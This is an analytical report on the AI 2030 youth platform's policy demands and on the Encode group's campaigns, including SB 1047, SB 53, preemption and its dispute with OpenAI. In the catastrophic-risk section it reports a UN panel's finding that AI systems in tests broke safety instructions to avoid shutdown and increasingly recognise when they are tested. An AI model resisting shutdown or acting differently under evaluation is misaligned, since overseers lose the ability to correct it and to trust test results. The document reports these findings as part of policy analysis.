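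AI 2030 bases its case for a ban partly on faults that engineers might fix, since autonomous weapons can malfunction and an enemy can hack them. Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), told NPR that she objects to algorithms making life-and-death decisions at all, which is "not something that you can fix with better technology". AI 2030 also states that without human oversight it becomes nearly impossible to assign responsibility for a misfire, while Hinds holds that the commander remains accountable under existing law.

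The ICRC had wanted binding rules within a year and said it regretted the outcome. Three days later, Spoljaric (2026), in *ICRC president*, told the UN Security Council that no weapon or method of war should put fighting beyond human control. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute expects autonomous weapons to spread in the meantime because, unlike nuclear weapons, they are easy to buy or even build. This makes a treaty more urgent but harder to enforce, since a manufacturing ban would have to cover small workshops as well as arms companies.

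Demand 17 covers only weapons without meaningful human control, so even a strict treaty would not apply to much of today's killing by drone. The UN attributes 80% of this year's civilian deaths in Sudan to drones, which people still control remotely.

The United States has adopted a much narrower rule. Its defence act for fiscal year 2025, which became law in December 2024, makes it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle that humans must act to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. A month earlier, Presidents Biden and Xi had agreed that humans should control the decision to use such weapons. Luke Drago, one of the platform's authors, had hoped for roughly this kind of agreement, and told the South China Morning Post in 2024 that catastrophic risk was "probably primed for international cooperation" between the two countries. But the US provision is a statement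 of policy without penalties, and it does not apply to the conventional weapons under discussion in Geneva.

### AI for peacekeeping

Demand 18 is for public and private actors to invest in AI that encourages peacekeeping and conflict resolution. It sets no amount, so even a small programme counts towards it. The UN's Department of Political and Peacebuilding Affairs (DPPA) used AI in 2020 to sort the opinions of large groups of Libyans and Yemenis in online consultations. DPPA's *Funding* lists technology and innovation among the priorities of the department's appeal for $170 million in voluntary contributions for 2023–2026. The appeal averages $42.5 million a year for everything it covers, from mediation to field offices, with no stated share for AI.

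The wider trend goes against the demand. Karim (2026) reports in *UN Peacebuilding Week* that military spending is soaring while funding for conflict prevention and the protection of civilians is collapsing.

### The evidence for catastrophic risk

The last four demands depend on the claim that AI could cause harm on a very large scale. Revanur and colleagues give the drug-discovery warning from the October 2023 letter as their main scientific evidence. They describe AI proposing tens of thousands of "lethal chemical warfare agents".

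The claim matches an experiment in *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022), in which Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues took a model normally used to find medicines and used it to find toxic molecules instead. In six hours it produced 40,000 molecules, many of which it predicted would be more toxic than the nerve agent VX, according to Sciencebase's *Whoops! AI might have invented 40000 new toxic nerve agents*. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) describes the work as a thought experiment that turned into a computational proof.

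It showed only that such a search is easy. The researchers themselves wrote of "virtual potential toxic molecules", a much weaker claim than "lethal chemical warfare agents". The predictions could be wrong, and a list of molecules does not show that anyone could make or use them. In *A different shade of grey*, von Csefalvay (2022) called the fear unreasonable and said the world already has enough chemical warfare agents. That is a fair point about chemical weapons, because a shortage of candidate molecules is probably not what holds attackers back.

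The experiment also fits the demands badly because it used a specialised model and, as the researchers stressed, the search took little computing power. An authority monitoring foundation models and large data centres would probably not have noticed it.

More recent evidence is closer to the fears expressed in AI 2030. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI each added safeguards to new general-purpose models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. The International AI Safety Report 2026, a research review backed by more than 30 countries, found growing concern about biological weapons and cyberattacks, according to Security Management's *New International AI Safety Report Spotlights Emerging Risks*.

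In July 2026 the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a UN body of 40 experts, warned that the gap between AI's abilities and the means of managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". It reported that AI systems in laboratory tests had broken safety instructions to avoid a shutdown. Leading systems are also getting better at recognising tests, which makes the results less reliable. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quotes Yoshua Bengio, who signed AI 2030 and co-chairs the panel, as saying that science "currently cannot guarantee" that AI will not cause catastrophic harm. The panel's report reflects a broad consensus among its members, although they did not each have to endorse every point.

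None of this shows how likely a catastrophe is. The panel describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments, in which the evidence they need may come too late to act on. This is a reason to start early with measures that are useful in any case, such as testing. It is a weaker argument for a powerful new world body, because mistakes in setting one up would do serious harm.

### A global authority

Revanur told Quach that a global body was "one of the central calls of the entire statement," though she expected it to take years and meet pushback. Demand 19 would give the body four main powers, none of which any international body holds over AI in general.

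| Proposed power | Nearest thing in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Set central safety standards | Voluntary technical standards |
| Limit the spread of the most dangerous capabilities | National export controls and companies' own decisions on release |
| Monitor the movement of large-scale computing and hardware | US controls on chip exports |
| Enforce the rules on every participant | None |

AI 2030 also limits this demand by saying the authority should discourage "excessive regulatory burdens on low-risk applications" to protect innovation and competition. The document does not define low risk, so the limit would depend on whoever runs the authority.

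Since AI 2030 came out, the United Nations has created two bodies, a scientific panel and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) sets out their powers. The panel summarises existing research once a year, in reports that may inform policy but not prescribe it. The dialogue lasts up to two days, and governments use it to compare experience with companies, academics and civil society. Neither body may deal with military AI. Both depend on voluntary contributions and existing UN staff. The General Assembly may reconsider their future at the session beginning in September 2027.

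The first dialogue was due to open in Geneva on 6 July 2026, according to UN News' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026). The next will take place in New York in May 2027, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page. The dialogue's co-chairs are to seek "common understandings" among governments on priorities. These could eventually lead to shared standards, but they fall far short of creating an authority that can enforce them.

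An agreement between the United States and China could cover most of the hardware that the authority would monitor under demand 19, which would make the authority easier to build. The United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15%, according to estimates that the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cites. But either government could make the authority pointless by staying out. The Trump administration told the Security Council in September 2025 that it rejected global governance of AI, and in February 2026 it voted against the appointment of the panel's members. China has proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with an emphasis on development and access rather than restraint.

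### Would an authority serve the largest companies?

Critics of AI regulation often warn of regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules to suit themselves. A global authority could be especially vulnerable. Small companies may be unable to afford the paperwork that large ones can, and a licence to develop the most capable systems would be worth more if few competitors held one.

In Fortune, Sunny Gandhi, one of the five authors, called the concern understandable but wrote that there is "no legitimate alternative to secure AI systems", because traditional regulation cannot keep pace with the technology. This does not really answer the critics. If regulators can't keep up, they will rely on the companies for expertise, which is one way capture happens. The UN panel found that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the skills to assess the most capable models. The panel itself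 has a similar problem, since four of its 40 members work mainly for large US technology companies. Tony Oweke, who represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, points this out in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*.

Gandhi makes a stronger point elsewhere in the same article, that OpenAI's chief executive asked Congress for regulation while the company worked in private to weaken the EU's AI Act. Companies therefore influence the outcome whether governments write strict rules or weak ones, and leaving AI unregulated would not remove that influence. AI 2030 also contains some protection against regulatory capture that he does not mention, such as the limit on burdens for low-risk uses and the call in demand 22 to apply antitrust law. It does not propose conflict-of-interest rules or public funding for the authority's own experts,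 which would have helped more.

The charge that the authority is unrealistic is harder to dismiss. Gandhi rejected small steps, but the UN has taken only small ones so far. AI 2030 is more cautious than he is. It concedes in demand 22 that consensus between governments will take time and tells national regulators to "start moving now".

### A shared institute

Demand 20 is for a global AI safety institute modeled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, whose member states pay into a common budget for shared staff and machines. The institute would employ leading scientists to make AI models fairer, easier to control and easier to understand.

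Ten governments and the EU agreed at the Seoul summit to work together on the science of AI safety. An international network of national AI safety institutes followed in November 2024. Its members include the United States, Britain and the EU, but not China. The institutes test models together and compare methods. In December 2025 the network dropped "safety" from its name, which now refers to measurement and evaluation. Britain and the United States had already dropped the word from their own institutes' names.

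The network has no common laboratory or budget, and it cannot make a company hand over a model. Some research does cross borders. In July 2025 Britain's institute launched a £15 million fund for work on keeping AI under human control, with Canada's institute and several companies as partners. This research is enough to rate the demand "partly met", though only just, because the demand is mainly for an institute.

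With a shared laboratory, governments would also have to decide how much research to share with rivals, because work on dangerous AI abilities may be useful to attackers or commercially valuable. CERN does not face this difficulty, since physicists can publish what they learn about particles.

### Benefits and environmental costs

Demand 21 asks governments to spread the benefits of AI more evenly, reduce its environmental harm, and invest in uses, such as health care and farming, that help emerging economies. Britain and Canada jointly fund AI research in Africa and Asia, and other donors run similar programmes. More than a billion people now use conversational AI every week, but the UN panel found adoption in the global South "lagging far behind". It also warned that countries need data, skills and working institutions, as well as access, to get much out of the tools.

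Governments have done less about the environment. The EU requires developers of general-purpose models to document the models' energy use but does not limit it. The International Energy Agency projected in 2025 that data centres' electricity use would more than double by 2030, to about 945 terawatt-hours a year. Cleaner power could reduce the resulting emissions, but rising electricity use makes this half of the demand harder to meet each year.

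### National rules for foundation models

In Demand 22, AI 2030 asks each government to track the training of foundation models, require evaluations of the most advanced systems, and make developers liable for negligence. The United States had a form of tracking when AI 2030 came out, because President Biden's executive order required companies to report the largest training runs and share safety test results. Those requirements ended when President Trump revoked the order, and state laws have since partly replaced them.

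California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and the heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, in effect from 1 January 2027, is similar, and Illinois's SB 315 adds third-party audits.

| Part of demand 22 | Verdict on the state laws | Reason |
|---|---|---|
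| Tracking of training | Partly met | They give officials information about developers and incidents, but little about training as it happens |
| Required evaluations | Partly met | Developers assess their own models, and Illinois adds outside audits |
| Liability for negligence | Not met | The main sanction is a fine, which does not compensate victims |

On tracking, SB 53 defines which training runs make a company a frontier developer, but it does not require the company to tell the state when one begins. The public learns about a model when the developer releases it with a report on its uses and limits. Large developers must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. New York will have an office in its Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers, but it will monitor companies more than individual training runs. A fixed computing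 threshold can also miss dangerous models as developers learn to build more capable models with less computing power.

SB 53 comes closer on evaluations. A large developer must publish and follow a framework that explains how it tests for catastrophic risk, which the law defines as the risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. By the time it releases a new model, the developer must summarise its assessments and disclose how much outsiders were involved. However, it can choose its own tests and its own threshold for acceptable risk. Illinois's audits address part of this weakness, because an outsider can find that a company has broken its promises. But an audit against the company's own framework will not necessarily show whether the framework was good enough.

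Liability is the weakest part. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, and New York's can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Those are small sums for companies with revenue in the billions, and the money goes to the state. Someone injured by a model must still rely on ordinary negligence law, and it can be hard to prove that a developer's carelessness caused the harm. Audit reports and published frameworks may help them in court by showing what the company knew and what it promised.

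SB 53's revenue threshold weakens the claim that safety rules entrench large firms, because a start-up with little revenue does not have to write a framework, even if it trains a very large model. The drawback is that a small company with a dangerous model faces lighter rules.

The EU goes further on all three parts. Since August 2025, developers have had to notify the European Commission within two weeks once a model's training passes 10^25 operations, or once they know that it will. Of the five governments named in demand 22, the EU comes closest to tracking training. Developers must also evaluate these models, including by trying to make them misbehave. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to adopt new product liability rules that cover software, including AI. Victims will have to show that a product was defective and caused their harm, but not that the developer was negligent.

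China requires security assessments for many public AI services, and much of the focus is on what content the services are allowed to produce. Britain and India rely mainly on voluntary arrangements for the most advanced models. So only the EU has binding rules on all three subjects, and the US laws don't cover most states.

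## What Encode and other youth groups did next

Encode has worked on only a few items from what Revanur called its "to-do list". Most of its campaigns since May 2024 have been about demand 22, on national rules for the most advanced AI models. None of the eight "recent wins" Encode listed on its website in August 2026 is about retraining, basic income or a global authority.

| Campaign | Result | Nearest demand | Outside evidence of Encode's part |
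|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047 | Vetoed, September 2024 | 22 | Strong, as a named sponsor |
| AI in nuclear launch decisions | Law, December 2024 | 17, loosely | Weak |
| Deepfake pornography | Law, May 2025 | 2 | Moderate, as one of many supporters |
| California's SB 53 | Law, September 2025 | 22 | Strong, as a named sponsor |
| New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 | Laws, 2025 and 2026 | 22 | Moderate |
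| Ten-year block on state AI laws | Defeated, July 2025 | None | Moderate, as one of many opponents |
| OpenAI's restructuring | Completed with conditions, October 2025 | None | Strong on taking part, weak on effect |

Encode does not credit AI 2030 with any of these results. Revanur did not mention it in a long May 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit, about the group's campaigns. Some of the campaigns are also older than AI 2030. State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, and members of Congress proposed a rule on AI and nuclear launches in April 2023.

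### From SB 1047 to SB 53

SB 1047 would have covered AI models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and $100 million to train. Developers would have had to follow a written safety plan, hire outside auditors and keep the ability to shut a model down. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or similar harm. The state's attorney general could have sued a developer whose carelessness led to such harm, so the bill came closer to AI 2030's demand for liability than later state laws did.

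In California, an outside group that sponsors a bill can take part in negotiating its text. A release from Wiener's State Senate office lists Encode Justice as a sponsor, alongside the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and Economic Security Action California. Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 our side of the story*, a blog post sympathetic to the bill, credits the three sponsors with much of the bill's detail and support. Revanur says her group helped bring in labour unions and Hollywood actors.

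The legislature passed SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. Meta, OpenAI and several Democratic members of Congress had opposed it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). Newsom objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones could be just as dangerous. The drug-discovery experiment that AI 2030 cites supports his point.

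Newsom then asked a group of experts for recommendations. They favoured transparency and whistleblower protection, which became the core of Wiener's next bill, SB 53. Encode sponsored it with Economic Security Action California and the Secure AI Project (Encode, 2025). The new bill had no shutdown requirement or limits on release, and the sponsors gave up outside audits during the negotiations.

Revanur told 80,000 Hours that SB 53 covers models used only inside companies mainly because Encode resisted industry efforts to remove that provision. Few people outside the negotiations could confirm this, but Encode did have good access. Seve Christian, Wiener's lead staff member on SB 53, now directs Encode's California policy.

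Encode had also changed its mind about the small steps that Gandhi rejected in 2024. By 2026 Revanur was recommending that advocates turn safety measures some companies already follow voluntarily into law for the whole industry. She thought SB 1047 might have been too aggressive too soon, and said even the word "liability" seemed "politically toxic". Encode has therefore postponed the part of demand 22 on which the states have done least.

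This approach risks making a weak first law the model for later ones. Revanur responds by pointing to Illinois, which added the audits that California had dropped. Encode says it helped pass both the Illinois law and New York's RAISE Act, and that it stood beside Governor JB Pritzker when he signed the Illinois law. Local television coverage quoted Gandhi on the law but also noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had supported it. A bill is easier to pass when the companies it regulates have accepted it, so the Illinois law is weaker evidence of Encode's strength than a win over their opposition would have been.

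### Deepfakes and nuclear weapons

In December 2024 Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation, another advocacy group, started a petition against AI-made sexual images and led a letter from more than 30 organisations. In both, they asked the House of Representatives to pass the TAKE IT DOWN Act and the DEFIANCE Act before the end of the year. The DEFIANCE Act would let victims sue the people responsible.

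The House passed neither bill before that Congress ended. The TAKE IT DOWN Act returned in the next Congress and passed the House by 409 votes to 2 in April 2025. Senators from both parties had written it, and Melania Trump had campaigned for it. Encode's claim to have "helped pass" the act is fair, but the vote was so lopsided that the act would probably have passed without the group.

Encode makes a larger claim about the nuclear provision in the 2025 defence act, which it calls "our provision". It says it worked with the Armed Services Committee offices and led a coalition that included former defence officials and arms control experts. Encode overstates the result when it says the law means a nuclear launch "must always require positive human action by the President", because the provision only states a policy.

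### The fight over preemption

A federal law can block state laws on the same subject, which lawyers call preemption. In 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year block on state AI laws into a budget bill. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

Encode called itself "instrumental" in rallying the opposition and said it had led five open letters in six weeks, representing more than 150 organisations and 850 parents. But the opponents included 17 Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *AI Regulation and Federalism*. The governors probably carried more weight with a Republican Senate than open letters did. The compromise that might have saved the block collapsed when Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee withdrew her support. Blackburn wanted to protect her state's musicians from voice cloning, and Revanur counts Nashville singers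 among Encode's allies.

The Trump administration then tried other ways to limit state AI laws. An executive order in December 2025 created a Justice Department task force to challenge these laws in court and barred states with "onerous" laws from some federal broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal rules could override a law like Colorado's. The privacy group EPIC replied that neither the president nor the commission has the power to preempt state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

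Congress does have that power. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported on a House draft by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts. Encode and five other groups had campaigned to keep Trahan from supporting preemption, with a petition signed by more than 3,800 Massachusetts voters. She still introduced the FRONTIER Act with Obernolte on 23 July. In November she published an outline of a revised version that would let states keep laws more protective than the federal one. The petition may have helped change her position, but Massachusetts legislators had also pressed her, and her party had just won the House.

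Technology companies object to the cost of following different rules in each state. Their trade group CCIA counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025 and estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out that the estimate depends on the group's own assumptions. Most of the sum is extra tax revenue that CCIA expects from faster adoption of AI.

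AI 2030 calls for national rules, and a strong federal law would meet demand 22 better than a handful of state laws. Revanur told 80,000 Hours that her coalition would accept a federal law only if it went further than the states had. The White House wants a "minimally burdensome" national standard, so Encode has good reason to defend the state laws until Congress offers something better.

### The dispute with OpenAI

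OpenAI began as a nonprofit and later planned to turn its business into a more conventional for-profit company. Elon Musk, a co-founder who now owns a competitor, sued to stop the change. Encode filed an amicus brief, a statement to the court from an outside party, supporting some of Musk's arguments. It also helped lead Not For Private Gain, a campaign to keep the nonprofit in charge.

In August 2025 a sheriff's deputy served Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, with a subpoena from OpenAI while he was having dinner at home. OpenAI also subpoenaed Encode. SB 53 was in final negotiations at the time, and OpenAI asked for all of Calvin's private communications about the bill, according to Goldman (2025) in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law*. OpenAI also asked for any documents on Musk's role in founding Encode. Calvin said none existed, and Encode handed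 nothing over. He made the subpoenas public in October, after Newsom signed the bill, and accused OpenAI of trying to intimidate its critics.

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied that subpoenas are a normal part of a lawsuit. He said Encode had supported Musk without fully disclosing its funding, which raised "legitimate questions". The question about funding was reasonable because one of Encode's donors, the Future of Life Institute, had received $10 million from Musk in 2015, although this doesn't show that he funded Encode. But OpenAI did not need Calvin's messages about a California safety bill to find out who paid for a brief. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote that the affair "doesn't seem great".

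Encode claims to have "improved the outcome" of the restructuring. In May 2025, after hearing from civic leaders and the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI said it would leave the nonprofit in control. The attorneys general could have blocked the plan, but they let it go ahead in October with conditions on safety and governance. Encode was one of many groups urging them to act, and its own effect is hard to measure. Musk's lawsuit did not settle the matter either, because a jury found in May 2026 that he had sued too late.

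Revanur says relations with OpenAI have since improved. During the dispute, she expected to meet the company's lobbyists in every state where Encode worked, so she published a conciliatory statement accepting that OpenAI could reasonably worry about collusion.

### From youth movement to advocacy team

When AI 2030 came out, Encode Justice described itself as a youth movement with members on every inhabited continent and more than 50 autonomous chapters. It dropped "Justice" from its name in the autumn of 2024. The old name still appears in Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action's *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), dated 29 September. About a month later, the group called itself Encode in a statement on a Florida teenager's suicide and still claimed to be the world's largest youth movement on AI,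 with 1,300 members.

Encode soon dropped that description too. In its release on the nuclear provision at the end of December, it described itself as "a leading voice in responsible AI development and national security" that promoted American technological leadership. Donald Trump had won the presidential election between the two descriptions, and the new wording better suited a Republican Washington. By August 2026, Encode described itself as "a small advocacy team" that wanted AI to work "for the American people".

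Encode grew from three full-time employees in October 2025 to a staff of ten in July 2026, all based in the United States. The staff included lawyers and a former Commerce Department adviser, but nobody with a chapter or volunteer role, according to Encode's staff page. Three of AI 2030's five authors, Revanur, Gandhi and Billen, remained. A fourth, Luke Drago, continued working on the economic part of the platform outside Encode. He co-wrote *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), a series of essays arguing that governments and companies may stop investing in people once AI can do their work.

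Revanur told 80,000 Hours that unpaid high school and college volunteers could flood a member of Congress with calls, but this rarely produced the results Encode wanted. The fate of individual chapters is less clear. In August 2025, the Electronic Frontier Alliance's *Encode Justice GA* page still listed one in Atlanta under the old name, but did not show whether it was active.

She also said she could not credibly call herself "the voice of the people", because people's views on AI vary so much and are often half-formed. AI 2030 had claimed that Encode Justice represented millions of young people. Encode now asks groups with a direct interest, such as parents whose children died after using AI companions, to speak for themselves. This is more honest than the old claim, but it leaves Encode without its original purpose of organising young people.

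### Other youth groups

Other groups have kept that purpose. Design It For Us, the online safety coalition that signed AI 2030, joined Encode's petition to Trahan. Its policy lead, Kaitlynn Cherry, wrote as a young person from Massachusetts and asked Trahan to listen to others like her. Encode's Adam Billen, also in his twenties, spoke in the same release about children, families and workers but did not mention his age.

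Young People's Alliance, which began in North Carolina, campaigns on social media and AI companions. In January 2025 it joined Encode and the Tech Justice Law Project in a complaint to the Federal Trade Commission against Replika, a companion app. They accused the app's maker of deceptive marketing and of designing the app to make users emotionally dependent. The complaint directly addressed the concern in AI 2030 about lonely people and chatbots, and the commission could act on it without a new law.

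Both groups have a narrower focus than AI 2030 and work mainly in the United States. Some large international events have instead involved young people through contests. The Indian government invited 13- to 21-year-olds to enter AI projects in a contest linked to its February 2026 summit in New Delhi, and the UN's AI for Good summit in Geneva in 2025 included a youth robotics competition. Young people take part in such contests as future inventors and get no say over the rules for AI, which is what Encode Justice sought for them by releasing AI 2030 before the Seoul summit.

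### What young people think about AI

Surveys suggest that many young Americans share the platform's worries about work. In the Harvard Youth Poll of November 2025, 59% of the 2,040 respondents aged 18 to 29 named AI as a threat to their job prospects. Fewer named immigration or the outsourcing of jobs.

In a 2025 Gallup survey of 3,465 members of Generation Z, aged 13 to 28, 41% said AI made them feel anxious and 36% said it made them feel excited. A year later, in a Gallup survey of 1,572 people aged 14 to 29, the share who felt excited had fallen to 22%, while the share who felt angry had risen from 22% to 31%. The later results fit AI 2030's urgent tone better than the earlier ones.

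American teenagers are more hopeful about AI's effect on their own lives than on society. When the Pew Research Center surveyed 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17 in autumn 2025, 36% expected AI to have a positive effect on them personally over the next 20 years, and 15% expected a negative one. For society as a whole, 31% expected a positive effect and 26% a negative one.

The evidence on companionship is also mixed. AI 2030 describes a real problem for some users, but most teenagers have not replaced their friends with AI. Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, found in spring 2025 that 72% of 1,060 American teenagers had tried an AI companion and about a third had used one for social interaction or relationships. But 80% of the users spent more time with real friends than with the companions.

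These surveys covered only the United States, and they are little help in judging support for a weapons treaty or a global authority. Someone who fears losing a job to AI may still oppose a world body that monitors computer chips. The results are therefore better evidence that Americans share the platform's concerns than that they support its remedies.

### Objections to the group

Encode's record partly supports the charge that AI 2030 was naive, since the ambitious bill failed and a weaker one passed. Revanur replies that the first bill helped the second pass, because it built a coalition and led Newsom to appoint the experts whose advice shaped SB 53. That is plausible, since he appointed them after the veto. But public alarm about AI had also grown by 2025, as she acknowledges, and a more modest bill might have passed the first time.

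Another possible objection is age bias. Encode Justice used to say that its generation had a unique stake in AI, "more so than any other". Older people also have much to lose, as the job applicants suing Workday show. The objection applies more to the group's rhetoric than to its demands, since none of the 22 would protect only the young.

The breadth of AI 2030 is a more serious problem. A group with ten employees cannot pursue 22 demands in dozens of countries, and Encode has not tried. The breadth did help attract signatories from both camps of AI researchers and campaigners. But Revanur now says it is much easier to unite people with different goals against a common enemy than behind a shared proposal. That would explain why the coalition against preemption has been much more active than the one that signed AI 2030.

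Conservative critics have focused on Encode's funding and party ties. Encode Justice relied mainly on the Omidyar Network for funding in its early years, according to InfluenceWatch. The Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left* (2026) reports that donors linked to eBay founder Pierre Omidyar still support the group and that several employees used to work for Democrats or left-leaning organisations. Encode and the Secure AI Project spent nearly $50,000 on lobbying in Nebraska in early 2026. In Utah, Encode gave $10,000 to the campaign of Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, days before he introduced an AI safety bill that the group supported.

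Billen told the newspaper that Encode is a "nonpartisan nonprofit" that works with both parties. Its record supports him, since it has backed bills by Republicans in Nebraska, Utah and Tennessee against the wishes of a Republican White House. A donation just before a bill looks bad, but advocacy groups often give to politicians who already agree with them, and Fiefia had sponsored a technology law the year before.

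Encode also says it takes no money from corporations, foreign governments or executives at top AI companies. This does not rule out money from investors in those companies, and one of its funders, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, gets most of its money from Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic. There is no evidence that Tallinn has influenced Encode's positions, but Encode could answer Kwon's complaint more fully by publishing how much each donor gives.
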